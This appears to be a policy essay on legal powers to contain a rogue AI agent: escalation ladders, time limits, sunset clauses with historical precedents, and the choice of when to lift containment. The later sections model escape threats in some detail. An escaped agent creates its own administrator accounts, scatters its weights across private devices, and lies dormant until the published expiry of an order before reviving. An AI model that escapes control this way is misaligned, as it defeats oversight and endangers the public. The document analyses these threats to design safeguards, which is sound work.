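A usable ladder gives every step a trigger, a decision-maker, a maximum duration and a review. Published severity scales mostly help with the trigger.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort incidents by how badly they affect people and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but falls below the US government's economic-damage threshold for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. Only the line between deviation and bounded loss of control could serve as a trigger, because nobody would be left to respond to strict loss of control. That line depends on economic damage, which is hard to estimate in the first few hours.

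Gruetzemacher uses three classes. Class 0 covers measures up to the closure of a single data centre, Class 1 includes shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network, and Class 2 means widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure. These classes are circular as triggers because an incident belongs in Class 1 if it merits significant restrictions on infrastructure, which is what the official is trying to decide. His separate grid for hostile AI systems is more useful because it compares two things officials could estimate before choosing a measure, namely how capable the system is and how deeply it has embedded itself in critical infrastructure.

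The US cyber incident severity schema, which the Obama administration published in 2016, handles triggers better because officials can act on a forecast without waiting for the damage. It rates incidents from level 0 to level 5 by their likely effect on things such as public health, national security and the economy. Level 3 means a demonstrable effect is likely, and level 5 means an imminent threat to lives, government stability or large-scale critical services. But the levels only organise the government's response, usually by setting up a coordinating group from level 3 upwards, and do not authorise anyone to switch anything off.

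China's official guidelines for generative AI emergencies set out four severity levels. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests measures for the response phase, including suspending public and internal access to a dangerous model and having computing providers withdraw the hardware it needs. Most of the paper's proposals concern an earlier stage, when developers commit to safeguards that apply once a model reaches a certain level of ability.

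Such commitments can weaken. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. METR's policy director worried that without clear thresholds, risk could rise gradually without anyone reacting. A containment ladder with vague steps has a similar problem, because officials could keep tightening an order without ever having to justify it again.

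The table shows what a fuller ladder might look like for an AI agent running in the cloud. The steps and times are illustrative.

| Step | Trigger | Decision-maker | Maximum duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent down | Credible signs that it is ignoring its operator | Duty officer | 7 days | Supervisor, within 2 days |
| Suspend accounts | Evidence linking those accounts to the agent | Senior official | 3 days | Official from another agency, within 1 day |
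| Isolate a cloud region | Suspending accounts has failed or probably would, and serious harm is likely | Minister | 12 hours | Judge, before any extension |
| Stop the provider | Nobody can tell which regions are clean, and mass casualties or the collapse of essential services are likely | Head of government | 4 hours | Judge, before any extension |

Harsher measures have shorter time limits because their harm to bystanders builds up faster. Under a four-hour limit, somebody would have to make a fresh case for keeping the provider offline for longer.

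Gruetzemacher also wants a more senior decision-maker at each step. This makes rash orders less likely, but reaching a minister at night takes time. A deputy could have the power to isolate a region for one hour while officials find the minister. The AI Kill Switch Act lists some comparable measures but does not set separate conditions for each.

### An invented case: one cloud region, nine hospitals

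Suppose a cloud company runs 12 regions, each a group of data centres serving a different area. An AI agent has escaped its operator's control and is running in one of them. Engineers have found 40 customer accounts that it controls, and there may be more. It is trying to break into a water company's control system. Nine hospitals keep their patient records in the same region. Officials could suspend the 40 accounts, isolate the region from the network or shut down the company's entire cloud service.

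All three options have a legitimate aim and are rationally connected to it. Stopping the provider fails the necessity test. If the agent is confined to one region, isolating that region contains it just as well, and shutting down the other 11 adds harm without adding safety.

Choosing between suspending the accounts and isolating the region is harder, because an agent that can create its own administrator accounts, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, might keep operating after engineers suspend the accounts they know about. Suppose the engineers think suspending accounts has a 70 per cent chance of stopping the agent and isolating the region has a 95 per cent chance. Suspension would then leave a 30 per cent chance that the attack on the water supply continues. That risk is probably unacceptable, and if so, isolation is necessary.

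To assess fair balance, officials should count only the extra benefit of isolation, 25 percentage points, since the milder measure would already have provided the rest. They must weigh this against the harm to the hospitals. Staff may manage for a few hours with paper notes and local backups, but after a day they may be cancelling operations and treating patients without knowing their allergies. Isolating the region could therefore be proportionate for six hours but not for three days.

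Whether isolation is proportionate also depends on what the agent is doing. If it were sending spam, isolation would be disproportionate from the first minute, even though the agent would be just as far outside its operator's control. A trigger based only on loss of control doesn't account for this difference.

Officials should also look for options that are not on the original list. They might first move the hospitals' records to another region, or keep a single monitored connection open for them. Either could give the agent a way to escape, so engineers would have to judge whether they could inspect the traffic well enough. This work is much easier if the provider already has a list of which hospitals use each region, which the players in RAND's exercise lacked.

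If the engineers find the agent in a second region, officials can isolate that one too. Stopping the provider becomes proportionate only if the threat is grave enough to justify cutting off every customer, and either nobody can tell which regions are clean or the agent has taken over the central software that runs them all.

### A ladder that got stuck

The US colour-coded terror alert system suggests that the lower levels of a graduated scale can go unused. The government introduced it in March 2002 with five levels: green, blue, yellow, orange and red. It started at yellow, and Heritage Foundation's *The Current Threat Level* supports the common claim that officials never lowered it to blue or green. They used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain to the United States.

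Officials raised the alert level above yellow eight times, sometimes only for particular industries or cities. Seven of these increases ended with a return to yellow after 10 to 101 days. The eighth came in August 2006. Its red alert lasted three days, but its orange alert for all flights was still in force when the government scrapped the system in April 2011, more than four and a half years later.

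The triggers were part of the problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-9/11 National Threat Notification Efforts* found that officials sometimes seemed to raise the level on speculation that an attack might happen, without new information about a threat. At other times they warned of a heightened threat without changing the colour. Fear of blame probably mattered too, because an official who lowered the level just before an attack would have had to justify the decision, while one who left it at yellow took little personal risk.

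A 2009 expert review proposed making blue the normal terror alert level and lowering any raised alert within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it, according to Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*. Of the seven earlier increases that ended in a return to yellow, only two were lowered within 15 days.

Each alert under the replacement system does have an end date, which the Department of Homeland Security calls a "sunset provision", although the secretary can extend it. But this limit has hardly been tested, because the department issued no alerts in the system's first four and a half years. In December 2015 it began issuing bulletins, which describe general trends and do not need a specific threat. In its guidance on bulletins, the department promises only a timetable for re-evaluating the threat. In practice bulletins had expiry dates too, but for several years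 the department issued a new one about every six months. Security Sales & Integration's *DHS Reissues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* records one such renewal, in May 2018.

Unlike these warnings, containment orders stop people's work. A large cloud provider and its customers would press hard for a return to normal, and few people had as strong a reason to fight a yellow alert. A small developer with an unpopular product could exert much less pressure. Milder measures are also more likely to linger, because extra monitoring or a slower service annoys people less than a shutdown, so the lower steps of a ladder most need an automatic return to normal.

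### Starting high and stepping down

Escalating one step at a time may be too slow for AI. Suppose an agent doubles its number of copies every hour, and officials need three hours at each step to learn whether that step worked. By the time they reach the third step, one copy has become 64. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a capable system has escaped but has not yet made backups elsewhere. If officials use only mild measures during that window, they may later need much harsher ones.

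The proportionality test does not require officials to try milder measures first. A measure can be necessary if the milder ones would not work well enough, including because they would take too long. In the invented case, officials could isolate the region at once if they had good reason to think that the agent was about to leave it. They would have to explain why suspending accounts would probably fail, but would not have to try it. The automatic circuit-breakers that Gruetzemacher proposes for accidents can also start with a severe measure, because their designers can make them quick to reset.

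Officials could always claim that there was no time for a milder response. Starting with a severe response is easier to defend if it has a short time limit and officials must justify every extension. The 2006 alert for flights stayed at orange for four and a half years, and under this rule officials would have had to justify that level repeatedly.

For hostile AI systems, however, Gruetzemacher himself advises keeping each measure in place until officials have verified that the threat is gone, because a system that survives could start again once they relax. It might hide dormant copies on people's devices and monitor the news for signs that containment is ending.

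That is a strong reason not to reconnect everything when a timer runs out, but it does not justify keeping everything off. Engineers could clear the hospitals' machines first and reconnect those while the rest of the region stayed isolated. They could also restart machines in the restricted "safe mode" that Gruetzemacher suggests, which limits what a surviving copy could do while they check. When the time limit expired, officials would then have to show, machine by machine if necessary, why anything still offline had to stay offline.

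## Do sunset clauses end emergency powers?

A sunset clause ends the power to issue orders, unlike a time limit on each order, which leaves officials free to issue another. These clauses have a mixed record. Counterterrorism powers have usually outlasted their first deadline, sometimes by decades, while most of Britain's main pandemic law ended on schedule. Sunset clauses can also end laws that nearly everyone wants to keep.

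### Why the default matters

If a legislature does nothing, a permanent law stays in force and a temporary one ends. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that this difference has large effects because passing any law is hard. To repeal a permanent American statute, its opponents need majorities in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoes the repeal. Opponents of a temporary statute only have to stop its renewal at one of those stages. When the first Congress debated whether a law on import duties should expire, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an end date, the president or a single house could block its repeal.

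A sunset therefore strengthens legislators against the executive. An agency that wants to keep its power has to ask legislators to renew it, and they can demand figures or amendments in return. Gersen adds that lobbyists who will need legislators' votes again have more reason to be honest with them, and the same should be true of agencies.

His other main argument is that a temporary law lets legislators act at once against a new danger and put off the permanent decision until they know more. When a danger is new, they have little evidence, and people tend to overestimate risks that are recent, vivid or catastrophic. Gersen thinks temporary laws should be the normal response to newly recognised risks. Loss of control over AI seems to be such a risk, since there have been few incidents and experts disagree widely about the danger. But Gersen warns that the benefit may disappear if legislators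 examine a law less carefully because it is temporary.

That warning leads to the main objection, that a sunset makes a harsh law easier to pass. To see why, suppose a law is worth *v* a year to its supporters, and they value each year at a fraction δ of the year before. By Gersen's formula, a permanent law is worth *v*/(1 − δ). A law that is certain to expire after *n* years is worth only 1 − δⁿ of that. With δ at 0.9 and a five-year sunset, the share is 41 per cent, so supporters seem to have given up a great deal.

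If the legislature renews the law at each deadline with probability *p*, the share becomes (1 − δⁿ)/(1 − *p*δⁿ), which rises to 87 per cent when *p* is 90 per cent. Supporters who expect renewal have conceded very little, while opponents who expect the law to lapse believe they have won a major concession. The two sides can then agree on a power that the legislature would have refused to grant permanently.

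*Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) notes that many writers call sunsets a "spoonful of sugar" because they make emergency powers easier to accept. Legislators put off the serious debate until the renewal date, and then hold a short one. *Approach with Caution* (Molloy, 2021) concludes that without effective review, sunsets can help governments acquire emergency powers and then fail to stop those powers becoming normal.

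### What the studies found

Researchers have tested parts of this argument, but mostly on ordinary laws. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, asked whether a sunset helps a bill pass, using bills from the US Congress of 2007 and 2008. They couldn't just compare bills with and without sunsets, because legislators may add one when a bill is in trouble. They therefore used the number of children a legislator has, which they took to affect whether the legislator adds a sunset but not to affect the bill's chances in any other way. They estimate that a sunset has an average effect of 60 per cent on a bill's chance of becoming law, and about 20 per cent for the bills that contained one.

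The size of this effect is doubtful. Legislators with many children may also differ in age, religion or party, and any of these could affect whether their bills pass.

Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,639 American adults. Each read about one proposed law, on either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. The law had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, and it had no sunset, an ordinary sunset, or one that depended on an evaluation. About 90 people read each of the 18 versions.

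Sunsets did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict Fagan and Bilgel, since legislators, unlike survey respondents, can trade their votes for a sunset. Neither study tests what happens just after an attack, when harsh laws may pass easily even without a sunset. The US Senate passed its main surveillance law after 11 September 2001 by 98 votes to 1, so the sunset is very unlikely to have decided the outcome.

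The most useful study of whether temporary laws end comes from Israel. Bar-Siman-Tov summarises his research on the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*. Temporary laws rose from 3.49 per cent of legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41 per cent in the nineteenth, and most of those he studied expired. But his summary gives no separate figure for emergency laws. One of the best-known Israeli examples, a 2003 security law restricting family reunification with Palestinians, was repeatedly renewed until 2021, when it lapsed after a tied vote. The Knesset passed it again the next year.

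Anti-terrorism laws seem to expire less often than other temporary laws. Molloy and colleagues cite an international study by the legal scholar John Finn, who found that such laws very rarely expire. A likely reason is that many ordinary temporary laws serve a purpose that ends, such as running a trial scheme, while nobody can announce that terrorism is over. AI containment powers would probably resemble anti-terrorism laws in this respect.

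The largest claimed benefits of sunset clauses are for American states, which began in 1976 to put expiry dates on agencies and later on regulations. In *An Iridescent Sunset*, Quandt and Jones (2026) compare states before and after they adopted these rules, using about 60 years of data starting in 1963. They estimate that sunset clauses raised output per person by $14,000, or 59.8 per cent. An Archbridge Institute summary of the research gives an increase of about 27 per cent within ten years, and a meaningfully smaller effect when the researchers exclude poorly matched states.

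Even 27 per cent is hard to believe as the effect of reviewing agencies more often, and the states that adopted sunsets probably differed in other ways. When the researchers compared each state with a weighted mixture of similar ones, only Tennessee showed a robust gain, of about $3,000 per person. According to *New Research*, from the Cicero Institute, the think tank where Quandt works, Tennessee's regulations expire within a year unless the legislature explicitly renews them. This is some evidence that a sunset works better when legislators have to act to keep a rule. But it is weak evidence about emergency powers, because a state can drop an outdated licensing rule more easily than a government can give up a power it thinks may prevent an attack.

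### The USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law mentioned above, in October 2001. Sixteen of its sections were due to expire on 31 December 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and set new deadlines for the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and orders for business records. Congress then renewed both several times.

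Those renewals were poor tests of the business-records power, known as section 215, because the public did not know how the government was using it. A secret court had interpreted it to let the National Security Agency collect millions of Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed this in June 2013. In January 2014 an official oversight board reported that it could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation.

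What followed illustrates Gersen's point about defaults. In November 2014 a bill to end bulk collection won 58 votes in the Senate but needed 60 to proceed, so the programme continued. But section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, and the programme would then end unless Congress acted. In May 2015 a federal appeals court also ruled that the section had never authorised bulk collection. The section lapsed for a day, and Congress then revived it in a form that ended bulk collection.

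Both remaining sections lapsed on 15 March 2020 because Congress failed to agree on another renewal, although the government had already stopped using its replacement phone-records programme. Investigators may still use the two sections in cases that began before then. The other 14 of the 16 "temporary" sections are now permanent, and the two that lapsed had lasted more than 18 years.

Molloy and colleagues say that Congress renewed the act after very limited evaluation, which is fair for most of its history. The 2015 renewal was an exception because a leak, an oversight board and a court had supplied information that earlier debates lacked. The sunset could not have produced that information, but it gave reformers a deadline by which their opponents needed a deal.

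### Emergencies that presidents renew themselves

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president, who holds the emergency powers, also renew them. Becky Little, writing for History.com, recounts how a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. The act ended all four. Under its rules, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains, each new emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it. A declaration unlocks powers in other laws, such as the power to freeze foreigners' assets. Congress can vote to end an emergency sooner, but the president can veto that.

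A US president can renew a national emergency with just a short notice. In March the White House (2026) continued a 1995 emergency over Iran for another year, saying that Iran still posed "an unusual and extraordinary threat". Fortune (2019) reported that 31 emergencies were in force in January 2019. The Preamble's more recent count is 48, and another recent count is slightly lower.

The oldest emergency still in force under the US National Emergencies Act dates from 14 November 1979, when President Carter blocked Iranian government property during the hostage crisis in Tehran. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, which runs to June 2026, records its latest renewal on 5 November 2025, nine days before its 46th anniversary.

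The same list shows that the one-year limit rarely ends emergencies. Presidents declared 33 emergencies under the act from 1979 to 14 September 2001. They later ended 22 of these by order, sometimes replacing them with new ones, and were still renewing nine in 2026. The status of one declaration from 1980 is unclear, because no president seems to have renewed or ended it.

That leaves one emergency, concerning Russian uranium, that clearly expired because nobody renewed it. The president had declared another emergency protecting the same property a year earlier. The 1995 Iran emergency also technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because its renewal notice came late, but the Brennan Center still lists it as in force. Emergencies usually end because a president decides to end them, which would be possible without a sunset clause.

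Most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreigners, who have little influence in Washington. An American AI company would complain much more effectively if the government switched off its model. Even so, letting the Secretary of Homeland Security renew a containment power by notice would encourage the same routine renewal.

### Britain's temporary terrorism laws

Emergency laws in Britain were once normally short-lived. According to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020), from 1689 onwards Parliament gave an expiry date to every law suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. Up to 1777, these laws lasted five months on average.

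The modern terrorism laws lasted much longer. On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and eight days later the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law. It banned the Irish Republican Army, allowed police to hold suspects for up to seven days without charge, and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. The act was due to expire after six months, but Parliament renewed it and then passed new temporary versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The Terrorism Act 2000 made many of these powers permanent in February 2001, after 26 years of temporary acts.

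Parliament tried a stronger kind of deadline. It could renew the 1984 act each year, but only for five years in total, after which ministers needed a new bill. Members can amend a bill, whereas they can usually only vote yes or no on a renewal order. But ministers had a majority, got their bill, and removed the five-year limit from the next act.

Expert reviews had limited influence. Viscount Colville, who reviewed the law for the government in 1987, recommended dropping the power to exclude people, but ministers kept it for another decade. The power lapsed in 1998, under a new government and shortly before the Good Friday Agreement on peace in Northern Ireland.

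Later renewals were often perfunctory. In 2003, four peers, including the minister asking for renewal, spoke when the House of Lords considered renewing the detention power at issue in the Belmarsh case. In 2006, only 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing the control orders that had replaced that power. A Commons committee later spent 32 minutes considering whether to keep the successor to control orders for five more years.

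Yet the deadline on the Belmarsh power mattered. The power was due to expire in March 2005, three months after the Law Lords found it incompatible with human rights, so ministers would have had to ask Parliament to renew it despite the ruling. They instead replaced it with control orders, which restricted suspects without imprisoning them. A permanent power would have left ministers freer to ignore the judgment.

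### France's emergency and the law that followed

French law allows the government to declare a state of emergency for 12 days, and only parliament can extend it. The government declared one on the night of 13 November 2015, when attacks in and around Paris killed 130 people. Officials could then put people under house arrest and search homes without a judge's permission. Parliament extended the emergency six times, and it lasted nearly two years, until 1 November 2017.

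A French National Assembly inquiry reported in early July 2016 that the state of emergency had been useful at first but that its effect had quickly faded. On 14 July, President Hollande announced that it would end later that month. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and within a week parliament extended the emergency for six months.

The inquiry's finding still held after the Nice attack, which if anything suggested that the state of emergency was not preventing such killings. But few politicians would vote to give up powers a week after a massacre, so the timing of a deadline can matter more than the quality of the review before it. Legislators would probably be just as reluctant to give up emergency powers over AI shortly after a serious incident.

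The emergency ended only once the government had a replacement. A law of October 2017 put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Police now needed a judge's permission to search a home, and officials could confine a suspect to a town but not to a house. These measures were also due to expire, at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

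A count of expiries would include the French emergency as a success, even though many of its powers survived in a weaker form. Requiring a judge's permission for searches was a real gain. Whether the outcome was good depends on whether one thinks France still needed these powers in 2021. A sunset vote should settle that question, and parliament decided that France did still need them.

### Powers that did lapse

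Parliament passed Britain's Coronavirus Act in about four days in March 2020. Most of it was due to expire after two years, but ministers could extend provisions by six months. The House of Commons also had to vote every six months on whether the temporary provisions should continue. If it voted no, ministers had 21 days to end them.

The government listed 40 temporary provisions in areas that Westminster controlled. Ministers ended 20 early, let 16 expire on 24 March 2022, and kept the last four for up to six months more. This was unusual by the standards of terrorism law.

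The six-monthly votes probably did little to end the powers. Molloy and colleagues record that the first review debate lasted about an hour and a half, and that Britain's equality watchdog complained of "minimal detail" in the government's regular reports. MPs had to accept or reject the temporary provisions as a whole, so they could not drop a bad one without also ending support for courts and hospitals. The act's power to detain people who might be infectious stayed in force in England until late 2021, although prosecutors had by then checked the charges police brought under it and found them all wrong.

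A better explanation is that ministers no longer needed the Coronavirus Act. Vaccines had made the disease less dangerous, the figures were public, and restrictions were unpopular in the governing party. England's lockdown rules had also been made mainly under a permanent public health act from 1984, so ministers could still order another lockdown after the Coronavirus Act expired.

Prospect described Scotland's equivalent law as having an absolute limit of 18 months. Before the 18 months were up, the Scottish Parliament passed another act to extend the limit. A legislature can always change a limit it has set, so even the strictest sunset clause can make renewal harder but cannot prevent it.

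Some terrorism powers have lapsed too. In 2006 Britain doubled the time that police could hold a terrorism suspect without charge, from 14 to 28 days, subject to yearly renewal. A new government let the longer limit lapse in January 2011. Police had held nobody beyond 14 days since 2007. In Canada, powers to compel testimony and make preventive arrests expired on 1 March 2007. The minority Conservative government had asked for three more years, but opposition parties voted the extension down. They included the Liberals, who had created the powers in 2001. Parliament restored the powers in 2013.

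In both countries the powers lapsed after a change of government, and police had rarely used them. An AI containment power may also go unused for years. Legislators might then drop it as unnecessary, although the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that none will happen.

### When a useful law lapses

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shows how a sunset can fail in the opposite direction. The Act helps people detect emergencies, though it is not itself an emergency power. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that companies that share signs of cyberattacks with the government or each other are protected from lawsuits, competition law and disclosure requests, provided they remove personal information. Similar protections would help a company that noticed someone else's AI agent in its network.

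Congress set the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), Congress revived it on 12 November until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again for several days. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026) dates the next renewal to 3 February, with expiry at the end of September. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reports another extension, to 11 December 2026.

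Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes wide support in both parties and both houses for keeping the law. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, would not accept a long renewal without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts. That dispute concerns a federal agency that shares the law's initials, CISA, and has little to do with the law itself. Gersen's argument about bargaining power also applies here. When a law ends unless it is renewed, anyone who can block renewal can demand concessions in return, including on other subjects.

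The 2025 lapse appears to have done modest damage so far. Companies went on sharing information but had to reassess their legal risks, according to Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025). Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share such information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining in.

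Companies can keep sharing information after a statute lapses, out of habit and in the hope that Congress will protect them later. The lapse of a containment power would have a greater effect on a government, because officials cannot lawfully order a shutdown under an expired statute.

Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that 35 business groups asked Congress in November for a ten-year renewal, partly because AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed. Only the House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year renewal. Starks adds that a change of committee leaders could alter this in 2027, but the law is due to expire again before then.

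### What made the difference

Molloy and colleagues believe that sunset clauses protect democracy only if they are clearly drafted and come with substantive review. The cases offer only limited support for this as an explanation of why powers end. Most of the Coronavirus Act lapsed after thin reviews. France extended its state of emergency despite a serious review, and British ministers kept the exclusion power for a decade after their own reviewer recommended dropping it. In Canada, the expiring powers lapsed even though committees of both houses had studied them and favoured keeping them with changes.

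Political need explains the end of emergency powers better than sunset clauses do. Powers lapsed when the government no longer wanted them, had a substitute, or lacked the votes to renew them. A sunset clause helps most when the government lacks the votes, because it then has to bargain or lose the power. It helps least when the executive can renew its own power, as American presidents do, or has a loyal majority and a frightened public.

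Review seems to have more influence on what a renewed power contains. Congress ended bulk collection of phone records after independent bodies had examined it, and the Belmarsh judgment led ministers towards a milder law. Molloy and colleagues could fairly reply that this is the right test, since they quote Finn's view that a sunset should be judged by the information and debate it produces, not by how often laws expire.

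The legislature should decide whether to renew AI containment powers, and it should receive an independent report well before the vote. If officials have never used the power, the report will need other evidence, such as how it performed in exercises. Legislators should be able to vote separately on throttling a model and shutting down a data centre, so that they can end one power and keep the other. The law should also guarantee a vote in each house before the deadline, which would stop a single committee chair from letting the power lapse over an unrelated dispute.

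## Can containment expire while a rogue AI may still be running?

If a containment order has a time limit, the AI system it targets may read the order and learn when it ends. The system could then stop all visible activity until that date and start again once its machines were back online. Officials who saw no activity would have to judge whether the threat had ended or the system was waiting.

### Waiting out the order

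To leave behind the dormant copies that Gruetzemacher warns of, a system would have to split up its weights before it was contained, scatter the pieces across many people's devices and leave a small program with the passwords. When restrictions appeared from the news to be easing, the program would revive the system with a prompt the system had written beforehand. The revived system would run slowly because its parts were scattered, but it could learn from its failed first attempt. This thought experiment assumes a system that is good at both hacking and long-term planning.

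Abolishing deadlines would not defeat a hidden program that waits for news that containment has ended. If containment ended whenever a minister thought it safe, the program could wait for the announcement. A published date does make hiding easier, because it fixes in advance how long the program must stay hidden.

Waiting also carries risks for the system, which can lose access when people replace their phones or engineers change stolen passwords. Gruetzemacher adds that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon may take large risks now. But a copy can survive without any plan to hide, as one did in July 2026 when OpenAI's staff overlooked it.

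Gruetzemacher thinks a government could be almost certain that a hostile system is gone only by keeping the containment in place indefinitely or replacing the network and computing equipment. He doubts that a government would go that far unless the damage was already close to existential. In any lesser emergency, officials will have to lift containment while some doubt remains.

### What a quiet day proves

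The figures in this example are invented. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a rogue system is still running. Containment costs $1 billion a day and prevents $20 billion of damage a day if the system is running. Containment is therefore worth keeping while that chance is above 5 per cent, since 5 per cent of $20 billion is $1 billion.

Each quiet day should lower the estimate, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. If the starting chance is *p* and monitoring would detect a surviving system on a fraction *d* of days, the chance after *n* quiet days is

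*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*].

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a rogue AI is running, and officials will lift containment once that chance falls below 5 per cent. If a running system would be detected on 30 per cent of days, the chance that it exists and goes undetected for five days is 0.2 × 0.7⁵, or about 0.034. The chance that no such system exists is 0.8. After five days without a detection, the chance that one is still running is therefore 0.034 / (0.034 + 0.8), or about 4 per cent, so officials can lift containment. If a running system would be detected on only 2 per cent of days, it takes 78 days without a detection for the chance to fall below 5 per cent.

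| Quiet days | Chance of survival, if active | Chance of survival, if hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 19.7% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 18.4% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 17.0% |
| 30 | under 0.01% | 12.0% |
| 78 | effectively zero | 4.9% |

Officials would rarely know which kind of system they faced. If the 20 per cent chance is split equally between the two kinds, it falls to about 12 per cent after five quiet days, and most of that is the chance of a hidden system. Containment would then have to last 43 days.

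Searching works much faster than waiting. If one inspection with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a hidden copy found nothing, the estimated probability that a copy exists would immediately fall below 5 per cent. In this example, the inspection would replace 78 days of containment costing $78 billion, so even a very expensive search would be worth paying for.

The model does not account for the system's ability to choose how visible to be. If the system does nothing until containment ends, *d* is zero and the estimate stays at 20 per cent. Taken literally, the calculation would then justify permanent containment, but it would overstate the benefit. Another day of containment only postpones the damage by a day unless officials use that day to look for copies or repair the weaknesses the system exploited, so that work has to justify long containment of a silent system.

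The model also treats each day as a new chance of detection. If the monitoring tools cannot detect a system running on people's phones, the seventy-eighth quiet day provides no more evidence than the first. The damage figure is also a guess, and the results are sensitive to it. If a real threat would do $200 billion of damage a day, the threshold falls to 0.5 per cent, and the waits grow to 11 days for an active system and 194 for a hidden one. The daily cost of containment also rises as hospitals and other users stay offline longer. Lifting containment is less dangerous if officials can reimpose it within minutes, before the system has spread.

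Somebody also has to choose the starting estimate of 20 per cent. If the agency that wants to keep the order chooses it, the agency can lengthen containment by picking a more pessimistic one. A court or legislature should therefore see the starting estimate, the detection rates and the reasons for both before the first renewal.

### Renewing on fresh evidence

The simplest safeguard is a short-term order that officials can renew only on new evidence. This keeps officials from renewing it out of habit, but if the statute requires evidence of recent activity, the order can lapse because the system stayed dormant.

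Renewal should therefore also depend on search results. Suppose an order keeps 10,000 machines offline for three days, and engineers clear 2,000 of them in that time. Officials could renew the order for the other 8,000 by showing that a copy of the AI might be on them. This could reward officials who search slowly by giving them more time, so each renewal should come with a timetable for the remaining checks and an explanation of any missed targets.

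Officials could get around these limits if they were free to let an order expire and sign an identical one the next morning. A useful precedent is *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Sloan*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1978. The commission, which regulates American stock markets, could suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten days without a hearing. According to the Court, the commission suspended trading in Canadian Javelin's shares on 29 November 1973, apparently over press releases it thought misleading, and then issued one ten-day order after another for more than a year.

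The U.S. Supreme Court held that the commission could not issue a series of orders based on a single set of circumstances, even if it regularly reconsidered whether the suspension was still needed. A concurring opinion left open whether a different emergency could justify a second order. It also criticized the commission for keeping its reasons secret while requiring the investor who challenged it to explain, under oath, why those reasons were wrong.

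That rule would be too strict for AI if copied exactly. A hidden system is the same threat on day eleven as on day one, so officials would have to release it even if they had found new evidence. The rule was more workable in *Sloan* because the commission had a slower procedure, with notice and a hearing, for longer suspensions. A containment law could do something similar by allowing a second order on the same threat only if officials have new evidence and a judge has heard from the company. This would be stricter than the British government's amendment 127, which requires no new facts.

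*Sloan* also shows that short orders can expire before a court has time to examine them. The justices heard the case anyway because the commission was likely to do the same thing again. A containment statute should expressly allow courts to rule on an order after it has expired.

### Rising majorities and hard limits

Judges can check the evidence for a particular order, but whether a country should stay in a state of emergency is a political question. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman 2004) proposes raising the majority needed to renew an emergency the longer it lasts. The executive could act alone for a week, or up to two if the legislature was not sitting. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority voted to continue it for two or three months. The next two months would need 60 per cent of the votes, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. In the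 US Senate, 21 of the 100 senators could then end the emergency by voting against an extension.

Ackerman had detention after terrorist attacks in mind. He argued that repeated votes by a bare majority would gradually make emergency powers seem normal, and that a president who will soon need the opposition's support has a reason to use the powers mildly. The scheme also lets cautious legislators support the emergency powers at first and oppose them later without looking weak. He said in The American Prospect that he was not committed to the exact numbers.

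On his fastest timetable, keeping the powers in force through the example's 78-day wait would require a 60 per cent vote, and keeping them through the 194-day wait would require an 80 per cent vote for the last few days. That seems a reasonable check on extending containment powers. It would not work for individual orders, because no legislature can vote every 12 hours on whether one cloud region stays offline.

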